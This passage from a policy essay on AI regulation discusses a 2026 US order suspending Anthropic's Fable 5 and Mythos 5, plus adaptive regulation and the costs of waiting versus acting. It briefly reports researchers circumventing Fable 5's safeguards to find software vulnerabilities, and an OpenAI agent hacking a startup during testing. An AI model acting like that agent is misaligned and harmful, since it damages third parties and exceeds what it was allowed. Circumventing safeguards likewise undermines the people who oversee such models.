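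According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had just issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

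The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, after 19 days.

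The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, and later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used another model.

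In practice, the government had the power to act. Commerce used an existing export law and did not need a new AI statute, which supports Rinehart to a degree. The government's legal right to act is less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, partly because people who use a model online never receive the model itself. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

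The order would also be less powerful against a company that can check nationality, because that company could obey it and keep serving Americans. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls are of little use once a company has published a model's weights. They also do little about a model that causes harm before its release. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Two members of Congress then introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

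As for the limit on losses, the episode shows that the government could undo its own mistake, since users regained access after 19 days, but not how much harm a dangerous model could do before the government reacted. Hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable 5 by the time of the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

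The information came three days after the release, from researchers at a company that invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it had some preparation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS.

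On this evidence, the US government has a crude option to stop a hosted model. It could switch the service off and on again, but it could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. It also did not explain publicly what danger it was addressing. Winter and Bullock had warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily and too harshly once alarmed, and what happened in June is close to that.

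More expertise might not have changed the outcome if the motive was partly political. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. In the earlier sections' models, the government uses its options only when they are worth using. A government that also uses them to punish opponents gets less value from them, and so does the public. Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers off their list because they fear such abuse, so their plan would help the government recognize a danger but would not settle which legal power it should use to stop one.

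Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, and Anthropic asked for much the same on the day of the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders. The voluntary testing framework the executive order called for has not removed the uncertainty. The White House finalized it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, still listed which models it covers among the unknowns. Companies know that the government can act, but they don't know what would prompt it to, a drawback of waiting that Rinehart acknowledged.

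### Rules that change with the evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk as a basis for policy, so they would give little weight to a calculation that begins with a 5 or 10 percent chance of danger. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly, and they oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers. Rather than simply wait, they want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which governments can pursue by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI.

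In practice this overlaps heavily with Winter and Bullock's list, although Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden transformation is much less likely. If change is slow, as they expect, we should also expect more warning. This argument is more convincing for job losses than for cyberattacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganize their work around AI.

A legislature can also pass a law early and plan to revise it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends this as the default for new technologies. Regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing, so they should review their rules periodically and update them as they learn. The paper adds that some technologies carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, which regulators should try to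 imagine by working through scenarios. It also notes that companies may get around a rule, or the rule may provoke a backlash, so regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

This weakens Rinehart's argument, which includes the option to delay a law but not the options a government has after passing one. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They would also err on the side of caution, because the harm could be close to existential.

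The value of being able to revise a law depends on whether legislators would do it. In the invented example, suppose a prepared government passes the strict law now, improves it if the danger becomes clear in time, and repeals it if there is no danger. If the law costs $5 billion before repeal, the expected cost at a 10 percent probability of danger is $57.5 billion, slightly less than the $61.4 billion for preparing and waiting. Waiting is better if the law costs more than about $9.3 billion before repeal. For the skeptic, who puts the probability of danger at 1 percent, that threshold is about $0.85 billion. Winter and Bullock think regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, which favors waiting unless the first law is very cheap or expires by itself.

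### Delaying a law and delaying research

The real-option reasons for postponing AI laws mostly don't apply to safety spending, though people often extend them to it. Rinehart objects to statutes that bind companies, may fit the technology badly and are hard to repeal. A research grant binds only the people who accept it, and the government can decline to renew it. Consumer protection law can substitute for a new AI statute while legislators wait, but not for an experiment that nobody has done. Research also produces some of the information that Rinehart wants legislators to have before they act, so if everyone postpones it, legislators may know little more in five years than they do today.

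One good reason to delay some research is Ord's worry that early researchers will study the wrong problem. This worry is about how useful the work would be, and it would hold even if the government could get all its money back.

The opposite confusion is to think that restricting what companies can build is justified because testing and research are cheap compared with the stakes. In the example, preparing costs $2 billion and is worthwhile even for the skeptic, but the strict law costs $20 billion and would leave the skeptic much worse off than doing nothing.

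Reporting requirements fall in between. They are rules that a legislature has to pass, but they mainly produce information. Requiring a company to send the government its existing test results costs little and may reveal a danger early, so it is more like a research grant than the Texas bill. Requiring a company to write a new assessment for every use of its model could cost a great deal, and the regulator could learn very little from it.
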